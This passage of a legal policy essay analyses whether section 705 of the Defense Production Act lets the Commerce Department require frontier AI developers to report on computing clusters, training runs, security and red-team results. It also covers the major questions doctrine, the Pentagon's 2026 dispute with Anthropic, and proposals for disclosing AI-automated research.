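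Industry was less united. Politico reported that industry advocates opposed the requirement, but SIIA had asked BIS only for less frequent reports.

The most careful version of the legal argument is by Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded and that AI can be a matter of national defense. The argument runs as follows:

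1. Section 705 covers only information that helps to enforce or administer the DPA, and the DPA's purpose is to make sure that critical goods and services are available.
2. Presidents have mostly used the Act against actual or foreseeable shortages. AI was not in short supply, since the AI market took in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order.
3. The order applied only to the most computationally intensive models, and it asked about their risks. That suggests the government wanted the answers for future regulation, not for supplying the military.
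4. Decisions about regulating AI have large economic and political effects, so courts should expect Congress to make them.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the argument. To show that Biden was worried about general social harms, Mehra quotes passages on fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI-generated content. They come from the order's introduction and statement of principles, which applied to the whole order. A court would start instead with the reporting section's stated aim of keeping reliable AI available.

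The National Taxpayers Union's doubts about the technology also look weaker now. It argued that AI was far from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction, and noted that a $5 million prize was still on offer for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The critics argue that the DPA can be used only in an emergency, that it is a law for production, not regulation, and that reporting is a first step toward licensing. A court could easily reject one of these claims and accept another.

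### Does the Act need an emergency?

Section 705 contains no emergency condition. Congress included one in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires the President to declare a national emergency before using its main economic powers. Other parts of the DPA also have emergency conditions. For example, Title III lets the President waive some of its requirements during a national emergency, and section 710 sets up a reserve of executives for "periods of national defense emergency". When Congress includes a condition in some sections of a statute and omits it from another, courts normally assume that the omission was deliberate.

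Other parts of the Act clearly provide for peacetime use. Section 107, which Mehra's own brief quotes, refers to meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The policy statement in section 2 also supports this reading, since it calls for continuous assessment of industry. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of the government's legal options, calls the claim that AI must present a national emergency "legally dubious". That seems right, so Rounds's objection fails as a reading of section 705, whatever its merits as policy.

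H.R. 7688, the pending bill to renew the DPA, supports this reading. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives committee approved would let the President use Title I only to address one of three things:

- a national emergency that the President has declared;
- a disaster that the President has declared under the Stafford Act; or
- a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined to exist.

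The drafters would have had little reason to add this condition if Title I already required an emergency. They also amended section 705 without adding such a condition to it.

The bill would narrow section 705 in another way, through two small edits that the Congressional Research Service overview doesn't mention. It would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion," so the information would have to be necessary to administer the Act, and courts would have less reason to defer to the President about what is necessary. It would also replace "in order" with "essential" in the sentence on industry studies, which would then cover only information essential to a study. The committee was apparently more concerned with limiting the amount of information officials could demand than with restricting when they could demand it.

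The bill has not become law, but its edits make it harder for a company to argue that today's section 705 is narrow, because deleting "or appropriate" would be pointless unless those words let officials ask for more information.

If the bill passed, requiring AI reports would be harder to defend. The test would be stricter, and with Title I confined to emergencies, the reports would inform fewer peacetime decisions. Officials could still argue that they need some information before an emergency begins, since a list of large computing clusters isn't much use if Commerce starts compiling it after a war has broken out.

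Critics' one good piece of historical evidence is President George H. W. Bush's warning against peacetime use of section 705, but it applied to only one program. *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992* (Bush, 1992) describes the Act as a tool for "unexpected national defense crises". In it, Bush directed agencies not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive techniques under section 705 for the program then in section 722, and to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily instead. He also confirmed that section 705 could still support other DPA programs. If the power had not existed in peacetime, he would not have needed to tell agencies when to avoid it. His restriction was a policy choice, and later Presidents chose differently.

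The Institute for Law & AI rejects the emergency argument but concedes that Biden's peacetime use of section 705 was aggressive by historical standards, and that an indefinite reporting duty was unusual. An emergency condition limits a power partly because the reason for a demand ends when the emergency does. Section 705 has no such limit, which leaves a gap in the reply to the emergency argument. Apart from the sunset, which Congress keeps postponing, the main restraint on a permanent demand is the requirement that the information help to administer the Act. A court that excused the government from showing an emergency would therefore have good reason to take that requirement seriously.

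### Is it a law for production and not regulation?

The attorneys general are right that the DPA doesn't give the government a general power to regulate how companies develop AI. But whether the government may ask those companies for information is a separate question, because gathering information neither compels nor restricts production. A company that filed a notice under BIS's proposal could still have trained the same model on the same schedule.

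The Act restricts private activity as well as encouraging production. Title I lets the President direct scarce materials away from civilian customers, section 102 prohibits hoarding, and Title VII lets the President block foreign takeovers. The Institute for Law & AI quotes a slogan from the debate that the Act is about production and "not restriction", but this leaves out a good part of the statute.

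Mehra's argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the slogan. Mehra would require a "nexus", or concrete connection, between the reports and the government's ability to meet defense needs, and takes the idea from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). In that case, the D.C. Circuit struck down President Bill Clinton's order against federal contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. *Reich* is an imperfect source for the test because the court ruled that the order conflicted with federal labor law. The nexus language comes from an earlier case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), in which the same court upheld President Jimmy Carter's wage and price standards for contractors, so the test can be fairly forgiving. Both cases also concerned a different statute, on government purchasing.

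Some test of this kind still has to apply, because section 705 requires a connection to administering the Act. That connection could exist even if AI is not in short supply. A large market can lack what the military needs, such as secure computing capacity available at short notice, and Title III covers projected shortfalls as well as present ones.

The thresholds are a better argument for the critics. If officials wanted to know how much AI the country could supply to its armed forces, they would presumably also survey mid-sized developers, including companies that make smaller models for drones or for analyzing satellite images. BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations excluded nearly all developers, which makes more sense if the aim was to watch for dangerous new capabilities than if it was to measure capacity.

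The government can partly justify starting with the developers of the most advanced models. These may be the models the military will most want, they may come from very few companies, and BIS could survey smaller developers separately. But these reasons don't explain why the government needed to know how well each model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Mehra and the government disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. The 2023 reports covered a similar subject, how developers protected their training and weights. Mehra even suggests that a President could require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, a requirement that would go well beyond section 705.

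### Is reporting a first step to licensing?

Unlike a licensing system, the reporting section of Biden's order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. BIS's proposal didn't either, and an alarming answer would have led directly to more questions. The National Taxpayers Union wrote that the order would make the executive branch "a gatekeeper for AI", but the government would need another legal power to block a model, and a company could challenge the use of that power when the government used it.

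The fear has some basis, however. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the government might try to use Title I to build a partial licensing system. It could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its requirements, or order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. The Institute considers this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and unlikely. But reports would make it more practical, because an agency can't control training runs without knowing who is planning them. A 2026 Lawfare analysis of whether the President could make companies submit models for vetting included the DPA on its shortlist of possible powers.

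Even people who favor more AI oversight doubt that existing law could support a full system of it. Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* lists the DPA among the powers a President could use to address AI, but the Institute's short answer to whether current statutes could support a full system of tracking and licensing is "no". A letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand in August 2026 argued that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework".

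The warning about licensing is therefore incomplete as a legal argument. A court would review the rule in front of it, and the possibility that a later President might abuse the information doesn't make collecting it unlawful. The warning would matter more if evidence showed that officials were collecting the information mainly to prepare a licensing system, which the DPA doesn't contain. It can also matter under the major questions doctrine, where courts consider, among other things, how much power the government's reading of a statute would give it.

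### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find a power of vast economic or political significance in vague statutory language and look for clear authorization from Congress. In the most recent major case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country.

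The majority agreed on the result but not on the doctrine:

- **Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett** relied on the major questions doctrine as well as on the ordinary meaning of the statute.
- **Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson** thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough, so the Court had no need of the doctrine.
- **Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito** dissented. In their view, the doctrine should not apply to this kind of foreign affairs case.

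The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) also describes these three camps. Del Terzo (2026) considers the doctrine's future far from settled in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*.

The part of the opinion that all six Justices joined helps the government on AI reports. IEEPA gives the President a long list of powers, including to "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", but the list does not mention tariffs or duties. Section 705 does mention reports, records and inspections, so the government would be using a power that Congress named. The dispute would be about what the government may use that power for.

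A President can't count on escaping the major questions doctrine by calling the DPA an emergency law. Before 2026, appeals courts disagreed about whether the doctrine applied to powers that Congress gives directly to the President. In cases about Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors, the Fifth Circuit applied it in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), while the Ninth Circuit held in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) that it did not cover the President. The Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the requirement had ended. In 2026, Roberts applied the doctrine to Trump and rejected any exception for emergency statutes, partly because such powers "tend to kindle emergencies", a phrase from a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson.

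But only three Justices signed that part, so it doesn't bind lower courts. The point may not matter much for AI reports, because BIS would probably issue the rule, as it tried to in 2024, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly applied the doctrine to agencies.

The doctrine still has more than three supporters on the Court. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito joined the majorities that used it against domestic programs in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). They might well use it again if they saw the AI reports as domestic regulation rather than national security policy. The government would have a respectable national security argument, but it would mostly be questioning American companies that develop commercial products in the United States.

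### Would reports from a few companies be a major question?

In *West Virginia*, the Court considered the history and breadth of the power an agency claimed, and its economic and political significance. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the tariff ruling confirms that significance alone is not enough and that the power must also be "unheralded and transformative", meaning that it has little precedent and would greatly change the government's role. Justice Gorsuch had proposed a wider test in *West Virginia*, under which political significance or billions of dollars in private costs would be enough, and some lower courts have followed it.

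The AI reports involve far smaller costs than the earlier cases did. In the table below, the figures for those cases come from Roberts's opinion, and the last row uses BIS's estimates.

| Case or program | Power the government claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Banning many evictions | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Requiring vaccination or testing at large employers | 84 million people |
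| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Shifting electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Canceling student loans | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Taxing imports from nearly every country | $4 trillion in projected deficit reduction |
| AI reports, proposed in 2024 | Requiring quarterly reports from up to 15 companies | About 5,000 hours of work a year |

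Suppose each of those hours cost $500, which is a generous rate for a mix of lawyers, engineers and managers:

5,000 hours × $500 = $2.5 million a year

Even if BIS had underestimated the work by a factor of 100, the cost would be $250 million, or 0.5% of the figure in the eviction case. Mehra acknowledges having no dollar figures but argues that compliance could delay new products and put American companies at a disadvantage. Some delay is possible, but BIS did not propose to make companies wait for approval. The companies are also among the best able to bear the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies the order would affect.

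Political significance is harder to measure. Mehra notes that state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80, and that members of Congress had introduced more than 120. AI is an important political subject, and a company could argue that Congress had considered regulating it and chosen not to. But the major questions doctrine concerns the importance of the power as well as the topic. If every demand for information about AI raised a major question, BIS would need clear authorization from Congress even to ask how many chips a data center has.

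The history factor is mixed. BIS has surveyed industry for decades, so its power to ask about capacity and security has precedent, but a standing duty to report how a company's own products might endanger the public is new.

A broad reading of section 705 could weaken the government's argument. In the eviction case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relied on a statute about stopping the spread of disease, and the Court asked whether the same reading would let the agency order free grocery deliveries for the sick. A judge could ask a similar question here. If section 705 covers information about any product that might threaten public safety, Commerce could demand quarterly risk reports from carmakers, chemical plants and social media companies, which would transform a defense-supply law. The government would avoid that problem by arguing only that it may ask what AI companies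 can supply and how reliable and secure that supply is.

A court would therefore probably not treat the AI reports as a major question on the narrow theory, but it might on the broad one, despite their small cost. If it did, Section 705 would have to authorize the reports clearly. It clearly authorizes questions about industrial capacity, because Congress expressly mentioned reports and industry studies, but not a program for monitoring dangers to the public. The doctrine thus mostly reinforces an ordinary reading of the text. It adds little to the case against questions about computing clusters and somewhat weakens the already weak case for the biological weapons questions.

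### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened a much more forceful use of the DPA. The dispute began in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon had originally accepted. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not agree to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, gives this account and infers from press reports that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I rather than the information power in Title VII.

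Title I's mildest power puts the government first in line for a product a company already sells. Rozenshtein regards this power as well established. In Rozenshtein's view, two other powers are largely untested: forcing a contract on a company, and allocating its services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary or appropriate.

The legal difficulty depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could respond that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce's own rules generally let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government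 here.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, though the government would have a stronger statute this time. Such a demand would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question. If training decisions are a form of expression, forced retraining could make a company express values it rejects.

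Reporting raises fewer of these problems. A company that tells BIS about its security still sells the same model on the same terms, and the government gains no right to use the model. Requiring a company to report facts to an agency in confidence can also raise free-speech questions, but less serious ones than ordering it to change what a model will say or do. An order to run new red-team tests would be the closest parallel to forced retraining, because the company would have to produce something that didn't yet exist, but section 705 doesn't authorize such an order.

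The Pentagon never carried out the threat. Lawfare reports that on the day of the deadline, the administration apparently dropped the DPA and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with the company to keep serving the military during a six-month transition. The law firm Jones Walker says the designation was based on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which is not part of the DPA. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. That litigation has concerned the designation and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, so no court appears to have decided whether Title I could have supported Hegseth's demand.

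When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act, two Democratic senators made an argument close to the one Republicans had made against Biden's order. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim argued that Congress had passed the Act to respond to emergencies and protect national security. The Cato Institute was more consistent and also called the Pentagon's threat an executive overstep. Rozenshtein notes the irony that Republicans had denounced Biden's "far more modest" reporting requirements as overreach.

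The episode gives critics better evidence than anything in Biden's order that a President might use the DPA to control an AI model. Reports on who is training which models, and who holds the weights, could make it easier to target such a threat. But the episode also weakens critics' argument that the reports have nothing to do with administering the Act. If the government can ever use Title I to obtain AI for the military, even just by having its orders filled first, it has a legitimate reason to find out which companies could supply that AI.

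## Testing each item in the AI reports against the statute

Even if the government may ask AI companies what they could supply, it has to justify each question separately, and a court could uphold some and strike down others. In *K Mart Corp. v. Cartier* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down one part of a customs regulation and left the rest in force, because the rest still worked and nothing suggested that the agency would have abandoned it without the part the Court struck. BIS did not request the same treatment in its 2024 draft, but its questions about data centers would plainly work without its questions about biological weapons.

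An item can qualify if its answers help officials use the DPA's other powers or if officials need them for a genuine industry study. Mehra would also require a specific, identifiable threat and a tangible defense need. Section 705 contains neither condition, but a question that meets both is easier to defend. Except where noted, the judgments below apply to a developer without a defense contract.

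| Item | Best link to the industrial base | Best objection | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and power of clusters | Shows which facilities could do defense work | Leaves out most smaller clusters | Strong |
| Planned training runs | Shows future models and future demand for chips | Training methods are not capacity | Arguable |
| Cybersecurity and physical security | Shows whether an enemy could sabotage a supplier | The military may not use this supplier | Arguable; strong for a defense supplier |
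| Possession of model weights | Shows who else could run the model | Mainly concerns theft, not supply | Arguable |
| Red-team results on cyber abilities and control | Shows what a model can do and whether users can rely on it | BIS asked about dangers, not performance | Arguable |
| Red-team results on biological weapons | Might guide spending on countermeasures | Measures a danger to the public | Weak |

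### Computing clusters

The cluster questions are the closest to a classic capacity survey. Location and total computing power are facts about equipment that don't depend on which model the owner trains. Officials can add up the reported computing power to get a national total. They can also use the answers to allocate data centers under Title I, since a cluster that trains a chatbot this month could run military simulations next month, though classified work would need extra security. Mehra's own list of lawful uses of the DPA includes protecting the supply chains for AI hardware used in defense, which officials could hardly do without knowing where the hardware is.

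The computing threshold is the main weakness. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the use of such thresholds. A cluster needed about 101,000 H100 chips to cross BIS's threshold, so ten separate clusters of 90,000 chips each would go unreported. Morrison Foerster also expected some companies to build clusters just below the threshold, as Nvidia had once designed chips to fall just below an export-control limit.

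This makes the survey less useful but probably not unlawful, since information can be "appropriate" without being complete. A fuller count would be easier to defend as a study of capacity. Chaudhry (2024) proposed one version, a registry to track large collections of chips, in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology.

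BIS drafted its rule less carefully than it developed the theory behind it. In the Federal Register, its list of topics for follow-up questions covers training, weights, red-team results and other safety matters, but not a cluster's location or power. BIS could still have asked about these, because the list was not exhaustive. The draft also applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, whereas Biden's order had covered anyone who possessed one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked whether a company would have to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter. The question is fair because data centers don't move, so an annual update would give officials nearly all the same information.

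### Planned training runs

A planned run affects supply in two ways. The military may want to buy the finished model, and until the run ends, it occupies chips that the President might want to redirect. BIS relied on the first point and did not mention the second, which is at least as strong. Requiring companies to report a run's date, size and expected length is therefore fairly easy to justify, and BIS also asks for forecasts in its ordinary surveys.

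Questions about training methods are harder to justify under the statute. BIS also asked how companies were training their models "to respond to different kinds of inputs", which concerns the design of the product. Mehra's complaint that Biden's order sought "abstract knowledge" applies well to this question. The government can answer that a buyer may need to know something about how the developer trained a model, since one trained to refuse all questions about explosives would be useless to a bomb-disposal unit. But that supports a few specific questions rather than a general inquiry into training.

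BIS would also have had trouble comparing the answers. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including the fine-tuning that follows the main run. SIIA pointed out that companies count training operations in different ways, and asked BIS to follow the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Without a common method, two companies could do the same amount of training and only one would report it. That would make the reports a poor basis for an industry study, although the problem is easy to fix.

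### Security and possession of weights

BIS's security questions covered two topics that need different legal arguments. One was protections for "the integrity of that training process", meaning protection against tampering. The other was protection of the weights, where the main worry is theft.

Tampering is a supply problem because a model might fail when a soldier depends on it if a foreign agent slipped corrupted data into its training run. BIS made this argument, and its 2011 telecom survey is a good precedent. The argument is a strong basis for requiring this information from a company that supplies the military or its contractors. For any other developer, BIS would have to show that defense users might reasonably want the model later.

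Theft of model weights doesn't reduce supply in the same way, because the developer keeps its own copy and can still sell access to the Pentagon. The harm is that an adversary now has the model too. That may be a serious military problem, but the government usually deals with it through export controls and counterintelligence. A law firm's note on Mondaq predicted that the reports would probably help Commerce refine its export controls or add new ones. Section 705 doesn't forbid that as a second use, but export control is not a DPA function, so it can't be the only use.

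A better argument for asking who possesses the weights, which BIS did not make, is that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A list of holders is therefore also a list of possible suppliers. If a fire or a cyberattack disabled a developer's own data centers, the Pentagon could turn to a cloud company that held a second copy. The item as a whole is arguable, but this argument doesn't work for a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, since the developer can't know who has them. It also doesn't justify asking for every detail of how a company guards its weights.

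### Red-team results

BIS's explanation named four subjects for red-team results, and they differ a good deal in how much they have to do with supply.

A test of how well a model finds and exploits software flaws measures both how dangerous the model is and how useful it would be as a product. The Pentagon and its contractors would pay for a model that finds holes in their own systems before an enemy does. Tests of whether a model can use software tools to affect real or virtual events are similar, because they show how much work it can do on its own. Whether a model might copy itself to other machines mostly concerns control, which any military user would care about. BIS could argue that the statute covers all three, provided it explains why the defense industry needs the results.

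The biological weapons tests have no comparable use. The United States gave up biological weapons decades ago and isn't looking to buy models that help build them. Officials would learn from a high score that the public faces a new danger. BIS's argument about countermeasures is partly persuasive, because an overall finding about what current models can do might well inform a decision to buy vaccines or detectors. But the government could get most of that information by testing released models itself or running a single anonymous survey. BIS would have a much harder time explaining why buying vaccines requires every named developer's results each quarter.

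The red-teaming results are the hardest part of the reports to defend because they concern what a customer might do to other people, and the DPA gives officials few ways to respond to a bad result. The definition of red-teaming, which BIS took nearly word for word from the White House order, made this harder because it includes tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Read literally, it might have required a company to report whether its chatbot gave biased hiring advice. BIS asked only for results from "relevant" testing, which probably excludes that, but a defense-supply regulation should not rely on one word for that.

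SIIA objected that companies often put safeguards in the customer application as well as in the model, so testing the model alone can make a product look more dangerous than it is. That's a serious problem for a safety regulator but may not be one for a defense buyer, since the military might buy the model without the consumer application. SIIA also said the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was still at an early stage and wanted BIS to refine its questions over time. BIS's legal power doesn't depend on the state of the tests, but a result that measures little is harder to justify as necessary or appropriate.

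BIS's last topic covered other safety information and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". This topic is too open-ended to judge as a whole, and "national security" is a looser term than the DPA's "national defense". BIS would have had to justify each question under this topic when asking it.

### Defense supply or safety regulation?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) focused its explanation in the Federal Register on the reliability and security that military users need, which supports the view that it was thinking about defense supply. Its announcement emphasized safety standards, but also called them imperative for national defense. BIS also set no passing score for the tests.

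The draft regulation itself is more awkward for the government. The proposed section on AI does not contain the words "national defense". It would not require companies to report whether they sell to the military, how many users they could serve, what they would charge or how quickly they could expand, although an ordinary survey of suppliers would begin with those questions. BIS could have added them, and the surrounding regulations concern industrial-base surveys. But a judge would notice that BIS made the safety questions mandatory and left the supply questions optional.

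The public comments partly support both sides. The two business groups, the Chamber and SIIA, did not dispute BIS's power under the DPA. The Chamber complained that complying would involve engineers, red teams, forecasters and lawyers across a company, and it asked for annual reports. SIIA asked BIS to request only records "narrowly tailored" to the national defense concerns in the proposal, which would have helped BIS in court. The groups did not concede that BIS had this power by leaving it undisputed, since a company may prefer to negotiate with a regulator before suing it.

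Some supporters valued the reports for safety. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* endorsed the official aim of keeping reliable AI available for national defense and critical infrastructure. Chaudhry wanted the quarterly reports to give a fuller picture of red-team results and safety practices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with AI that surpasses human abilities, thought the information might be crucial for understanding defense production and for "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development". The DPA gives BIS no general power to halt AI development, but MIRI's statement is an outsider's view of how the reports could be used. Critics could cite it as good evidence of BIS's purpose only if BIS had adopted it.

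The defense explanation is therefore convincing for sabotage and failures that would endanger a military user, but for biological misuse it reads more like a justification BIS found after Biden had chosen the question.

### An example: Fernhollow

Fernhollow is a hypothetical American company that sells a homework assistant to families and has no defense contract. It owns a cluster of 120,000 H100s in Ohio, linked at 400 Gbit/s, and plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose that the DPA is in force and BIS has adopted its 2024 proposed rule unchanged.

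At the dense speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the cluster's theoretical maximum is about 1.19 × 10^20, just above the threshold. If the run achieves 40 percent of that speed, it will take:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1.19 × 10^20) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 49 days

Fernhollow would have to notify BIS of the run in advance. If it bought the cluster years ago, it could argue that it isn't "acquiring" or "coming into possession of" anything, but the run alone triggers BIS's questions.

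BIS could demand the cluster's location and computing power on the ground that the government might need to allocate the facility under Title I, or as part of a study of national computing capacity. Fernhollow's customers don't matter for this purpose, because the same chips could do other work. BIS could also ask when the run will start and how long it will occupy the cluster. It would need a better explanation for its security questions. BIS could argue that the model behind a homework assistant might be general enough for a defense contractor to use, but Fernhollow could reply that no contractor has shown any interest. BIS would have the same difficulty justifying its questions about weights. Fernhollow's best objection would be to the demand for biological weapons results. If it had never run such tests, section 705 would not let BIS order it to start.

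If Fernhollow had a contract to supply a version of its model for Army logistics, questions about tampering, reliability and control would be much easier to justify, because a failure could leave troops without fuel. Questions about where the company keeps the weights would also be easier to justify, since the Army would want to know whether it could get service from a second site. The contract would barely help justify the biological weapons questions, because planning fuel deliveries has nothing to do with making pathogens. The Army could also write its own reporting terms into the contract, so officials would have less need for section 705.

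If Fernhollow has no contract but rents the cluster from a cloud company, it still has to report the run, because BIS's draft covered anyone "conducting" a large enough run, whoever owns the chips. It's less clear who has to report the cluster. The cloud company plainly possesses it, but a customer with exclusive use for several months might also have "come into possession" of it, and BIS did not define the phrase. Section 705 would allow BIS to question both companies, but BIS should get the location and total power from the cloud company. If both companies reported the cluster, BIS might count the same 120,000 chips twice. The cloud company would also know more about the building's physical security, while Fernhollow would know more about who can log in and copy the weights.

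Finally, suppose that Fernhollow owns its cluster again but a foreign company owns Fernhollow. The duty to report stays the same, because BIS's definition of a "covered U.S. person" included any entity organized under American law, regardless of who owned it. Questions about security and access to the weights become easier to defend, since a foreign government might pressure the parent company. Foreign ownership also makes the DPA's power to review foreign takeovers relevant. But the Treasury leads those reviews, and Commerce's ordinary delegation doesn't cover them, so BIS could not simply rely on that power.

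The result changes if the foreign parent runs the Ohio cluster directly instead of through an American subsidiary. BIS's definition covered individuals located in the United States, but entities only if they were organized there. A foreign corporation could therefore have owned a huge data center in Ohio without having to report it, while an American company would have had to report its branch's cluster in Norway. This gap is odd in a survey of the computing power the country could use in a war, and the statute did not require it, because section 705 applies to "any person".

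### How much of the work does AI do?

Neither Biden nor BIS explicitly asked how much a developer uses AI to build its next model. Digital Journal's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026) gives an example of what a developer might report. Anthropic said in September that Claude led more than a quarter of the company's research and development work and collaborated with staff on over 90 percent of tasks.

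*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 26, 2026) covers a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that would require such disclosure from developers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) describes how a reporting system could work for developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential quarterly reports on measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous AI work and the share of that work a human reviews. They would also report any material change within four business days. ARI adapted the schedule from the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

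Fernhollow would probably qualify. Its run would use about 141 million chip-hours, which would cost $282 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

Biden's order was broad enough for BIS to demand the same information, since it covered activities "related to training, developing, or producing" the models. The real constraint is section 705, and parts of ARI's proposal fit it quite well. BIS routinely surveys companies about employment and research, and asking how much a company depends on its own AI tools is a modern version of both questions. A developer whose AI does a quarter of its research may be able to expand quickly in a crisis if it gets more chips, without hiring scarce engineers, but it may also come to a halt if those tools fail. Knowing the share of computing power spent on internal research would also help officials use Title I, because they could redirect that capacity without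 cutting off the company's customers. Section 705 arguably allows a single survey on these points, and the case for it might be stronger if the Pentagon requested it.

The questions about human review are harder to assess. If nobody checks the code that AI writes for a training run, sabotage or a serious error could reach a model that the military uses, so BIS could reasonably ask a defense supplier about such checks. ARI, however, wants the answers so that the government can judge whether human oversight is still meaningful and update its safety standards in time. The DPA contains no such standards. The four-day notices would be the most difficult to defend, because no industry study requires notice of a change within four business days, a deadline suited to supervision.

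ARI doesn't rely on section 705 and would have Congress set the reporting categories in a new statute. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers publish figures on automation voluntarily and advise against a legal mandate for them. They do want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, which would require confidential reports to Commerce summarizing catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A bill like that can't settle what section 705 already allows, but BIS would have a much stronger legal basis if it used section 705 for a one-time or annual study of how AI changes the industry's capacity and left continuous oversight of AI that builds AI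 to a new law.

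## The procedure an agency must follow before demanding reports

A court can reject a demand for reports that falls within section 705 if BIS skips a required step before sending it. The steps depend on whether BIS sends a one-time survey, as it did in January 2024, or issues a regulation that creates a continuing duty to report, as it proposed in September 2024.

| Step | One-time survey | Standing reporting rule |
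|---|---|---|
| Define the scope and purpose of the inquiry | Required | Required, probably before each round of questions |
| Check whether another agency has the data | Required | Required, probably before each round of questions |
| Publish the rule and take comments for 30 days | Not required | Required |
| Get clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act | Required for ten or more recipients | Required, however few companies qualify |

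### Defining the inquiry

Section 705(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the President to issue regulations that set two conditions for using this power. A "competent authority" must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must be assured that "no adequate and authoritative data" are available from "any Federal or other ...".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements this procedure through 15 CFR part 702, which it issued in 2015 and reprints in *Industrial Base Surveys*. Under these rules, BIS may not send a survey until it has established a scope and purpose consistent with its DPA authority. BIS staff "of appropriate competence and authority" ensure this consistency, so neither the President nor the Secretary of Commerce has to sign anything.

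BIS doesn't have to publish its definition, but part 702 describes a letter sent with each survey that explains the survey's main objectives and how the results will help the government. A company's lawyer should read that letter first, because it is usually the best available evidence of what BIS decided before sending the survey.

BIS's current survey on industrial 3D printing shows how simple this step can be. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), the survey is meant to find out why qualifying printed parts for military use is so expensive and slow. Officials plan to use the answers to guide procurement policy, common standards and investment in new capacity. A manufacturer could easily tell whether a question belonged in that survey.

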